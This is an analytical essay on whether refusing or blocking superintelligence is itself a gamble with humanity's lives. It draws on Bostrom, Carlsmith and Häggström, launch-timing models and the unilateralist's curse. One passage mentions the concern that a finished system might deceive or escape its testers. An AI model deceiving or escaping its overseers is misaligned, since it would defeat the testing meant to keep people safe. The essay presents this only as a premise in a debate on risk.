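# Building, refusing or blocking advanced AI: is restraint also a risk choice made for humanity?

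## Building, refusing and blocking as three different choices

A few companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Many researchers, including some who work at those companies, think it could kill everyone. Critics say the builders are therefore gambling with everybody's lives. One reply is that refusing to build it, or stopping others from building it, is also a gamble. Safe superintelligence might prevent pandemics, nuclear wars and many ordinary deaths, and those dangers continue while no one builds it. Philosophers, AI researchers and campaigners disagree about whether these gambles are alike.

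Suppose that five developers can each build and launch the same powerful system, and all five want what is best for humanity. Each has privately estimated what a launch would be worth to humanity, in arbitrary units, where zero means humanity would be equally well off with or without the launch. The numbers are illustrative.

| Developer | Estimated value of a launch | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
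| A | +1.0 | Builds the system and launches it |
| B | −0.6 | Declines to build, and leaves the others alone |
| C | −2.0 | Declines to build, and lobbies for a law to stop the others |
| D | +0.2 | Has not decided |
| E | −0.1 | Has not decided |

Nobody in this example is greedy or careless. The five estimates average −0.3, so the group as a whole thinks a launch would be a mild mistake, but A can launch alone. Zero stands for the world without the launch, which has its own wars and diseases and so isn't safe either. A developer who misjudges those dangers will misjudge the launch, even with a perfect understanding of the machine.

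Initiating means building or launching an AI system that exposes everyone to risk. Abstaining means declining to build while leaving others free to do so. Blocking means making it impossible or harder for others to build. A blocker may also abstain, but need not be a developer at all. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence in October 2025. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised the statement, which has gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Very few of the signatories could build a superintelligence, so most have no project of their own to give up. They want someone with the necessary power to stop other people's projects.

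People often use "restraint" for both what B does and what C does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls both "capability restraint" and divides it into individual and collective restraint. Individual restraint is what one developer can do alone. It can "burn a lead", spending the time by which it is ahead of the next developer on safety work, or it can drop out of the race. A developer might drop out because the risk is too high, to reduce the pressure to race, or because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity even if another developer will do it anyway. In collective restraint, several actors slow down because of a deal among them or an outside authority. Carlsmith's international versions range from a treaty that every country joins willingly to a regime that one country imposes on the rest, and the means of enforcement he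 considers include cyber and physical attacks on dangerous projects.

A treaty can involve both abstaining and blocking. A country that signs gladly is abstaining, with a promise and some inspectors attached, while one that refuses to sign and then loses its supply of chips is being blocked. The reasons for abstaining and blocking are different. Someone who abstains can think that a developer is making a terrible mistake by building advanced AI and also think that others have no business stopping that developer. The side effects differ too. Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint, that it would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, applies much less to a developer who simply stops.

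Refusing and blocking can also be temporary. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably". Most of the argument is about how much delay is worth having.

### The risks on each side

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the rest able to recover would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe.

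By launching, A exposes humanity to transition risk, the one-off risk that creating superintelligence causes a catastrophe. This risk ends if the launch goes well. Background risk is the yearly risk from causes other than advanced AI, and it continues for as long as developers delay. Carlsmith uses a background figure of 0.1% a year for existential catastrophe, which adds up to roughly 10% over a century.

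Delay doesn't cause the background risk, but it forgoes whatever reduction in that risk safe AI would have brought. This forgone risk reduction equals the full background risk only if safe AI would have eliminated that risk. Suppose safe AI would have halved Carlsmith's 0.1%. Then each year of waiting forgoes 0.05 percentage points, and ten years forgo about half a point. Carlsmith would not be surprised if the years just after a successful launch were still quite dangerous, in which case the early reduction would be even smaller.

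Ordinary death is another background risk, and a much larger one. About 60 million people die each year, which Carlsmith converts to an average annual risk of 0.75% per person. Humanity survives these deaths, so the size of the background risk depends heavily on whether one counts individual deaths or the chance of human extinction.

### From "Astronomical Waste" to the dispute over pausing

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) set out the trade-off between speed and safety. He argued that the energy of the stars is going to waste when an advanced civilisation could use it to support worthwhile lives. He multiplied the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that contains our own (about 10^13), by the computing power that future technology might draw from each star (10^42 operations a second), then divided by the computing power needed to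 simulate one human mind (10^17 operations a second). By this estimate, every century of delay in settling the region loses about 10^38 possible lives. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion to a star, he still estimated that every second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though the losses from delay seem to call for the greatest possible hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades, so the chance of reaching the future at all matters far more than the date of arrival. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

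A simple model gives the same order of magnitude. Let the future last T years and produce value at a steady rate. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of that value. Lowering existential risk by Δp gains a fraction Δp. The two balance when

d = Δp × T

and with T at one billion years and Δp at 0.01, d comes to ten million years.

But this assumes that delay only postpones the benefits. Suppose instead that each year of waiting carries a 0.1% existential risk, Carlsmith's figure, and that safe AI would have removed it. Ten years of waiting then adds about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the point that the delay was meant to save. The same gain in safety now justifies a delay of about ten years, not ten million. Bostrom's 2003 maxim, to minimise existential risk, still holds, since background risk is existential risk too, but waiting no longer seems almost harmless.

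The 2003 paper also contains the other side of the present dispute. Some people hold a "person-affecting" view, on which morality is about people who exist now or will exist anyway, and failing to create new people is no loss to anyone. Bostrom thought a utilitarian with this view couldn't simply put safety first. She would have to weigh the danger that people die in a catastrophe against the danger that they die of old age before the arrival of technology that could have saved them.

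Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, then asked what happens when several actors share the decision and disagree. They showed that well-meaning actors will launch too often if any one of them can launch alone on a private estimate, as A does, and that projects will go ahead too rarely if any one of them can block the launch. The question had become practical by 2025, when campaigners were asking governments for a ban. In 2026 Bostrom returned to the subject with a paper that leans towards moving quickly.

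### Two claims about who gambles

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) illustrates the charge against the builder with a taxi ride in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A passenger is in a taxi with two family members when a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger says no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. He grants that the model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, nobody knows the probability of disaster, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people at risk. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström takes seriously but does not treat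 as decisive.

Critics often object that developers are building advanced AI without permission. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who objects that no developer has asked the rest of humanity to agree. On this view, only the builder risks other people's lives, because building creates a danger and imposes it on everyone, while refusing and blocking leave people facing only the dangers they already faced.

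Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding to kill everyone on Earth, so they deny that A's choice is much of a gamble. The title omits the condition about current techniques, and that condition leaves room for building a superintelligence later by other means.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reverses the familiar slogan and argues that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but going without it is also fatal, only more slowly. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person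 risks death for no good reason. On this view, humanity has no safe option, and anyone who recommends waiting is also recommending a risk.

The two slogans use "everyone dies" in different senses. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that all people die together and no one comes after them. Bostrom means that each person now living will die in turn, as earlier generations did, while new generations carry on. The difference may seem small to someone who cares only about people alive today, but it is enormous for anyone who also cares about future generations. Bostrom acknowledges that his 2026 paper considers only people alive today and leaves the wider view for later work. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this is too convenient and that the paper does not address consent.

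Bostrom's slogan also has a version for the whole species. The forum essay *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that a civilisation without advanced AI would stagnate, stay exposed to asteroids and ecological collapse, and never realise most of its potential. That would in itself be an existential catastrophe under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which includes the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. The essay gives little argument for its claim that nothing else could take AI's place. Its conclusion is about never building advanced AI, which is very different from pausing for five or ten years.

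### Four questions behind one word

People who argue about an "asymmetry" between building and refusing are often arguing about four different things: which option carries more risk, whose choice decides the outcome, whether an error can be undone, and who wrongs whom.

To compare the risks, one weighs the transition risk of launching now against the transition risk of launching later plus whatever humanity suffers or forgoes in between. The result depends on probabilities and values, but not on whether A or B launches, if their systems are equally safe. Bostrom makes this kind of comparison in his surgery analogy. So does the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who, as Häggström reports, is willing to accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI because AI might save humanity from other threats.

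An actor is decisive when its choice changes the outcome, given what the others do. If B, C, D and E all hold back, A's launch is decisive. Once A has launched, humanity faces the transition risk whether or not B refuses, so B's refusal neither protects anyone nor deprives anyone of a cure. A developer who refuses is therefore gambling with the lives AI might have saved only if no one else would have built the system in time. C's law is different because, if it passes and works, it determines what all the others can do.

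The three choices differ in how easily a mistake can be reversed. A's worst possible mistake would leave nobody alive to correct it. If B is wrong, B can start building next year, but that won't undo the deaths in the meantime, and a less careful rival may have used the time to build. C's ban might outlast the reasons for it or collapse early. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could sustain a worldwide halt for several decades.

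Finally, an estimate of risk cannot by itself settle who wrongs whom. Even if A is right that launching lowers the total risk to humanity, A has exposed eight billion people to a danger without asking them. A is less like Bostrom's patient, who decides about his own heart, than like a surgeon who operates on everyone at once. But Häggström concedes that no large project could ever go ahead if each person had a veto, and his later essay asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The same demand applies to C. C's law would take the chance away from a dying patient who would gladly accept A's odds and has not agreed to the law.

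## What refusing to build costs in other risks

Refusing to build superintelligence gambles with people's lives only if safe superintelligence would have lowered other risks, and the more it would have lowered them, the bigger the gamble. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom tries to work out what people alive today lose by waiting. He first compares launching now with never launching, then lets the launch date vary, then adds complications.

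### Now or never

Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, new medicine holds everybody's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

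which is true for any x below about 97%.

Most of that startling number comes from the 1,400 years. Suppose superintelligence improves medicine but leaves ageing untouched, so that the average person has 60 years left instead of 40. The limit then drops to one third. For the general case, let m0 be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m1 the rate after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now beats never launching when

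x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

A constant death rate of m a year gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so if life is equally good before and after the launch, the fraction is the old life expectancy divided by the new one. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case would rise from one third to two thirds.

But never building superintelligence is an easy alternative to beat, since everyone now alive dies under it, and few people in the dispute want it. Bostrom points out that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to want superintelligence eventually, so the practical disagreement is about how long to wait.

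### How long to wait

In the timing version, a launch today would kill everyone with probability p0, and safety research cuts that risk by a fixed fraction each year. A cut of 10% a year takes a 20% risk to 18%, then to 16.2%. Writing r for the equivalent continuous rate, the AI risk after t years is p0 × e^(−rt), and the average person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) / m1

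The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the long life that follows. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best moment comes when the AI risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

and that people should launch at once if the risk is already lower. In the table below, the second column comes from this formula and the delays are Bostrom's.

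| Yearly cut in AI risk | AI risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 5% | at 20% | at 50% | at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, a short wait is enough, but at 1% a year waiting barely reduces the risk while people go on dying. The longest waits make sense when progress is between these extremes or the starting risk is extremely high.

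The most alarming entry is for a 50% risk that shrinks by 1% a year. Waiting a year lowers the AI risk by only half a percentage point, while Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die in that time, so the best policy is to launch immediately despite a 50% chance of killing everyone.

That result is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. Bostrom next applies a discount rate of 3% a year, meaning that people care less about a year of life the further off it is, and the best wait in the same case rises from nothing to 29.1 years. The wait grows because discounting reduces the present value of a longer life. At 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of present life and one of 40 years about 18, so the limit in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to about 44%. He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and the best wait drops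 back to nothing. When he also assumes that people value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries, it becomes 4.4 years. All four sets of assumptions are defensible, yet the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years for the same AI risk and the same rate of safety progress.

When safety is improving, however, even an infinitely good life after launch doesn't justify every level of risk, because waiting raises the chance of reaching that life. With a 3% discount rate and AI risk falling by 10% a year, I calculate from Bostrom's formula that some delay is always best if the risk is above about 34%.

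### Where in the process to pause

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system under controlled conditions before full deployment. From then, he assumes some weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years and then a long period in which little improves. On these assumptions, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years and comes after the system exists. In many of his scenarios, hurrying to reach that stage is worthwhile.

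This counts against abstaining early, because a developer can't study a system it never builds. But the burst of progress is an assumption. The model also places all the danger at launch, so building and testing an undeployed superintelligence carries no risk in it. Someone who expects such a system to deceive its testers or escape from them will reject that second assumption, and therefore much of the case for hurrying.

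In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and the developer runs tests that a dangerous system tends to fail. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still help because the developer can launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures, which a fixed launch date doesn't allow.

Bostrom also warns that a real pause could go badly. People might pause too early, conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military projects exempt from the rules. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent. These dangers come mostly with blocking AI development. A leading developer that pauses to use its lead for safety work needs no enforcement agency,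 and its pause ends when a rival catches up, but Bostrom judges that any such lead is currently a few months.

### Whose waiting time counts

The best launch date differs for each person. An 85-year-old may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old very probably will and then faces a safer launch. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than comfortable people, because they have less to lose and less time left. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for the world as a whole moves earlier.

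Bostrom disagrees with the view that people who reach 70 or so have had a full life and lose little by dying, which would favour the young and therefore longer delays. He thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. He adds that old people care about their grandchildren, who would benefit from delay, but young people care about their grandparents too, and he expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

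### The same sum for civilisation

Carlsmith accepts the structure of this argument but applies it to civilisation as a whole, and is more willing to delay. Delay is worthwhile as long as each extra year cuts AI risk by more than it adds in background risk. If background existential risk is 0.1% a year, safety work has to lower AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. If what matters is the individual deaths of people now alive, the threshold is about 0.75 points a year. Carlsmith thinks safety work could easily exceed both thresholds for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

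Carlsmith's figure of 0.75% a year is much lower than Bostrom's 2.5%, which Carlsmith considers too high by enough to matter. Bostrom divides one by the 40 years that the average person has left, which treats the risk of dying as the same at every age. At that rate, about 22% of people now alive would die within ten years. Carlsmith's figure is based on the number of people who actually die each year, and it gives about 7% over ten years. His figure is better for a delay of a few years, because most people alive today are fairly young and most of their deaths are decades away.

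Using a constant annual death rate of 0.75% in Bostrom's formula, with AI risk starting at 20% and falling by 10% a year, raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is too long, because that rate would give people another 133 years of life on average, and the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. The best delay lies between the two figures, but much of the urgency in Bostrom's results comes from spreading deaths evenly over the coming decades.

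An illustrative example brings out the difference between counting individual deaths and counting existential risk. Let AI risk start at 10% and halve every five years, so that it falls at the continuous rate k = ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139 a year. Safe AI removes a background risk of b a year completely, and all that counts is reaching it. The chance of success with a launch after t years is

S(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − 0.1 × e^(−kt))

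Write p for the AI risk at time t. Waiting slightly longer gains k × p in safety and loses b × (1 − p), because a background catastrophe only costs something in cases where the launch would have gone well. The two balance when

p = b / (k + b)

If b is 0.1%, the best time to launch is after roughly 19 years, when AI risk has fallen to about 0.7%. The chance of success is then 97.4%, compared with 90% for launching today. If b is 0.75%, the best time is after roughly 4.8 years, when AI risk is about 5.1%, and waiting until then raises the average person's chance of living to see safe superintelligence only from 90% to 91.5%.

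With other risks at 0.1% a year, humanity could wait about 105 years before its chances were worse than if it had launched advanced AI today. At 0.75% a year, it could wait only 11 years.

All of this depends on the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. Bostrom's tables cover rates from zero to 99% a year. Carlsmith thinks the first years of delay would remove more risk than they add, but he calls this an intuition. It is reasonable when AI risk is high, because there is more risk to remove. If AI risk is 10%, safety work only has to cut it by a hundredth in a year, to 9.9%, to match a background risk of 0.1% for that year.

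### How dangerous the world is without superintelligence

Carlsmith's 0.1% a year comes from Toby Ord, who in 2020 put existential risk from sources other than AI at about 6% over a century, which Carlsmith rounds up to 10%. Ord's figure is a judgement, because there is no record of existential catastrophes from which to compute a frequency. Using 6% instead of 10% lengthens the best delay in the example only from 19 years to about 23. The background risk would have to be several times higher to change the advice much. At 0.5% a year, the best delay falls to about 7.6 years.

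AI itself might raise the background risk that high. Carlsmith thinks biological risk is plausibly growing as AI gives more people dangerous abilities, possibly faster than defences can improve. Bostrom lists the dangers of bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones and a major war triggered by a struggle over AI. He thinks the world is more likely to become more dangerous than safer around the arrival of superintelligence, because new medicines take years to pass through trials and reach most people. When he assumes that the death rate doubles at that stage, the best pauses get somewhat shorter.

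The risk therefore depends on when developers stop. If they stop before AI can help someone design a pathogen, the background risk stays roughly the same, but if they stop just afterwards, humanity faces the added danger without the superintelligence that might have countered it. Carlsmith notes that this is a reason to pause earlier, if at all, whereas the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects is a reason to pause later. Which reason is stronger depends on whether weaker AI systems are more useful for attack or for defence, and neither Carlsmith nor Bostrom offers evidence on that.

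Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence could lower these risks by advising leaders on the consequences of their decisions, helping countries coordinate to avoid war and countering new bioweapons. The biological claim is easier to believe, since vaccines and detection are technical problems. Nuclear war starts with a political decision, so good advice can prevent it only if leaders listen. A superintelligence controlled by one country might even give that country's rivals a reason to attack before the system is ready.

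How much humanity could gain also depends on how long the danger lasts. *Summary*, a forum digest of a paper called *High Risk, Low Reward*, explains that a high background risk makes future centuries less valuable because humanity is less likely to reach them. Preventing a single catastrophe is then worth only modestly more than it first seems, unless humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by a much safer one. A civilisation with a constant 0.1% yearly risk can expect to last about 1,000 years. If safe AI only halved that risk, the civilisation could expect 2,000 years, and Bostrom's now-or-never formula would put the acceptable AI risk at 50%. If safe AI cut the risk a hundredfold, the limit would be 99%. Humanity can therefore expect the enormous future that makes extinction so terrible only if something ends the background risk, and people who think only AI could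 do that have a strong reason not to refuse it forever.

### Growth and safety

Economists have studied the related question of whether faster growth makes the world safer or more dangerous. In Bostrom's summary, work by Charles Jones treats safety as a luxury good. As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives but an extra year of life stays as valuable, so they spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this to existential risk in a 2020 working paper. In his model, humanity can already build weapons that might destroy it but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth can raise the danger in the short run and still improve the odds of long-run survival, because it brings the safer, richer period sooner.

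If AI speeds up growth, refusing to build it prolongs the dangerous period. But faster growth helps most with dangers that people can reduce by spending more on safety. Launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone that day is more like running an experiment that might go wrong, and society's later wealth can't help if it does. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore gives some support to growth from ordinary AI tools, but much less to a launch that a few more years of work would have made safer.

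In 2024, Jones studied how long a society should run an AI that boosts growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom summarizes the answer as extremely sensitive to how quickly the benefits of extra income diminish. Suppose a life at today's income is worth 5 units and AI would make everyone ten times richer at a one-off risk. If every doubling of income adds about 0.7 units, the richer life is worth 7.3, and a risk of up to about 32% is acceptable. If the benefits diminish faster, so that even unlimited wealth would add only one unit, the richer life is worth 5.9 and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 15%.

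Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers mortality, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. Most of the case for accepting a large AI risk therefore depends on medical advances, and it's unclear whether those require superintelligence.

### Narrower AI as another route

A developer can refuse to build superintelligence and still build AI. In a proposal that Carlsmith discusses, Anthony Aguirre wants developers to give up on systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead. Aguirre hopes such tools could provide much of what people want from superintelligence. Carlsmith suspects they would provide less of this than Aguirre hopes, but agrees that safer designs could deliver many of the same benefits.

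Refusing superintelligence loses only the benefits that narrower AI can't provide. If narrower AI halved the yearly background risk (b) during the delay, and safe superintelligence would have removed all of it, refusal would leave the remaining half in place. In the worked example, lowering b from 0.1% to 0.05% lengthens the best delay from 19 years to about 24.

Bostrom recognises the same effect for individual deaths. He calculates that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. He doesn't expect such a breakthrough soon, and he treats it as a variation on his model without estimating how likely it is. That is a weakness because the paper's case for urgency rests on 170,000 deaths a day, and its main calculation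 should include the chance of preventing them by other means.

Freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them is a stranger alternative. Carlsmith replies that even a 50% chance of revival would only halve the individual's risk, and he thinks the real chance is well below that.

### People who do not exist yet

Häggström calls Bostrom's stated restriction to people alive today "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless-looking conclusions and then say that they merely follow from one moral view. He also doubts that the model describes what people alive today want. He expects that most of them would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Carlsmith similarly observes that if Bostrom's model captured people's self-interest, they ought to be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and they plainly aren't.

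In a note at the top of the online version, Bostrom grants that other important factors would affect the best date all things considered. He has also told critics that he doesn't endorse the restricted view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that it is useful to work out each part separately. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but a weaker one of his conclusion that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence, because that sentence doesn't mention future people.

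A footnote shows how much the restriction matters. Bostrom says that the probability of everyone dying could equally stand for the expected fraction of people who die. His calculation therefore treats a 20% chance that all eight billion people die the same as the certain death of 1.6 billion. Both are horrifying, but in the second case humanity survives and there are future generations.

Even a limited concern for those generations changes the answer. Take Bostrom's case of a 20% AI risk falling by 10% a year, where the best delay is eight months and people launch at a risk of about 19%. Suppose that people alive today would give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of everyone who might come later. They could then wait for about 11 years, and the AI risk at launch would be about 6%. (This uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%; a lower one would let them wait longer for the same sacrifice.)

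Waiting still carries risk when future people are counted, because a background catastrophe would take their lives too. Carlsmith gives future generations a great deal of weight, but criticises advocates of restraint who would delay AI over a risk of 1% or less, or until its safety is formally proven, without asking how quickly the risk is falling. In the worked example, if AI risk starts at 1% and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 2.4 years, and if AI risk starts at 0.5%, it is best not to wait at all.

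### When refusal forgoes a real reduction in risk

The table varies the inputs of the worked example, using illustrative figures. The first column includes only the background risk that safe superintelligence would remove but narrower tools would not.

| Background risk removed, per year | AI risk today | Fall in AI risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10% | halves every five years | 24 years |
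| 0.1% | 10% | halves every five years | 19 years |
| 0.5% | 10% | halves every five years | 7.6 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | halves every five years | 2.4 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% of its level each year | 9.9 years |

If AI risk is around 10% and safety research is making steady progress, refusing to build for a few years lowers the total risk to humanity, because it reduces AI risk by more than it adds in other risks. Launching immediately would be best only if the background risk that safe AI removes exceeded about 1.5% a year, roughly fifteen times Carlsmith's estimate.

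The case for refusing is weaker when safety research has stalled. In the last row of the table, waiting ten years raises humanity's chance of success by only about 0.05 percentage points, so almost any further harm from delay would outweigh the gain. Refusing also leaves humanity at greater risk than building would once AI is nearly as safe as research can make it, or if wars and engineered pandemics are much more likely than Ord thinks and superintelligence could prevent them. People who count only the deaths of those now alive would favor building years earlier than people who count the whole future.

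Permanent refusal is much harder to justify on these numbers. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90.5% chance of surviving a century without superintelligence, about the same as its chance of surviving a launch today at 10% risk. Its chance of surviving 500 years without superintelligence is 61%. Someone who wants to refuse forever has to believe that humanity will find another way to reduce its background risk, or that AI will never become safe enough to be worth launching.

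## The unilateralist's curse when one actor is enough to launch

The calculation of the best launch date assumes that humanity makes a single decision. If several developers can launch, though, whichever goes first sets the date. A launch is then an undertaking case, in which one actor is enough to make something happen.

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide a spot of hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues give this as an example of what they call the unilateralist's curse, a group's tendency to act too often when any one member can act alone.

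### The model

Let V be the true value of a launch to humanity. Nobody knows V. Each of N developers has an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and launches if that estimate is positive. The errors are independent and average zero.

Suppose V is negative, so that a launch would be a mistake. A developer launches anyway if its error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the chance of this is

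p = 1 − F(−V)

All N developers hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them launches is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Now suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. The middle column below comes from the formula. The last column gives the probability, p^N, of the opposite mistake, where a launch is worth +1 but nobody makes it because every developer underestimates it. The figures are illustrative.

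| Developers able to launch | Bad launch (V = −1) goes ahead | Good launch (V = +1) never happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82.2% | about 1 in 100 million |

Bostrom and colleagues say that the chance of a bad launch passes 50% with four actors, which is right to within rounding.

The group in the model acts on its highest estimate, although no developer is optimistic by temperament. As a group grows, its average estimate gets more accurate, but its highest estimate rises further above the truth. The same thing happens at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's worth wins and tends to pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse.

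### Why one refusal matters less than one launch

In the same five-developer example, B could refuse to launch whatever its own estimate is. If a launch would be good, B's refusal raises the chance that humanity misses out only from 0.01% to 0.06%, because any of the other four can still launch. If a launch would be bad, the chance that it happens falls from 57.8% to 49.9%. When good and bad launches are equally likely, B's refusal prevents about 150 times as much harm as it causes.

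Now suppose that A launches whatever its estimate is. A bad launch becomes certain, and the caution of the other four is worth nothing.

So the model treats launching and refusing differently, but without assuming that acts are morally worse than omissions. If B were the only developer, its blanket refusal would give up a good launch that it would otherwise have made 84.1% of the time, to prevent a bad one that it would have made 15.9% of the time. In the group of five, refusal loses little because four other developers can still launch. That also limits what refusal achieves, since a bad launch still happens about half the time.

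The curse also does harm only when the launch is a mistake. Having several developers protects well against excessive caution, and someone who is confident that superintelligence would be good for humanity should welcome it. If gains and losses are equal, as in the table, humanity does better with five independent developers than with one when the chance that a launch would be good is above about 73%. A critic who invokes the curse therefore has to argue that the launch would be bad, or at least that there is a serious chance it would be.

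### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Well-meaning actors who could each act alone should be reluctant enough to do so that, if everyone followed the same rule, the group would no longer act too often. The principle also covers projects that any one actor can veto, where the curse makes the group act too rarely. They describe three ways of following it.

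The most obvious remedy is for the developers to share their evidence and reasoning. If five developers pooled their estimates and acted on the average, they would go ahead with the bad launch in the example only 1.3% of the time. But people who have heard the same arguments often still disagree, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share.

A developer can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision to launch makes a difference only if nobody else launches, so it should ask what a launch would be worth if all the others had decided against it. Suppose there are two developers, that before seeing any evidence they think V is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors are as before. A developer with an estimate of +0.54 would, on its own, expect a launch to be worth about +0.27, since some of the estimate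 is probably error. Assuming that the other developer decided against launching because its estimate was below 0.54 lowers this expected value to zero. Bostrom and colleagues find that 0.54 is the best threshold for launching with two actors, and that it rises to 1 with four.

With four developers, the higher threshold cuts the chance of the bad launch from 49.9% to 8.8% but raises the chance of missing the good one from 0.06% to 6.3%. The threshold for five actors is a little above 1, so developer A in the opening example, whose estimate of +1.0 falls just short, ought to hold back.

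The remaining way is to defer to the group in action while still disagreeing in private, or in the paper's words, to "comply in action, defy in thought." The developers could hold a vote. In the example, a majority of five makes the wrong choice only 3.1% of the time, whether launching would be good or bad. If no vote is possible, each developer can imagine how one would go and act on the likely result. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce the chance of a bad launch to 15.9%, the same as with a single developer.

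In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists did something like this when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

Putting the launch to a vote raises the question of who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to launch only because they thought the project was a bad idea and never developed the means. In AI, a vote limited to those able to launch would exclude anyone who declined to found a company because they thought superintelligence was too dangerous. If every developer overestimates V by half a unit as a result, the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead with the bad launch rises to 84%, and even a majority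 vote among them gets it wrong about 17% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues consider extending the vote to everyone affected but don't settle the question.

### Would rational developers fall for it?

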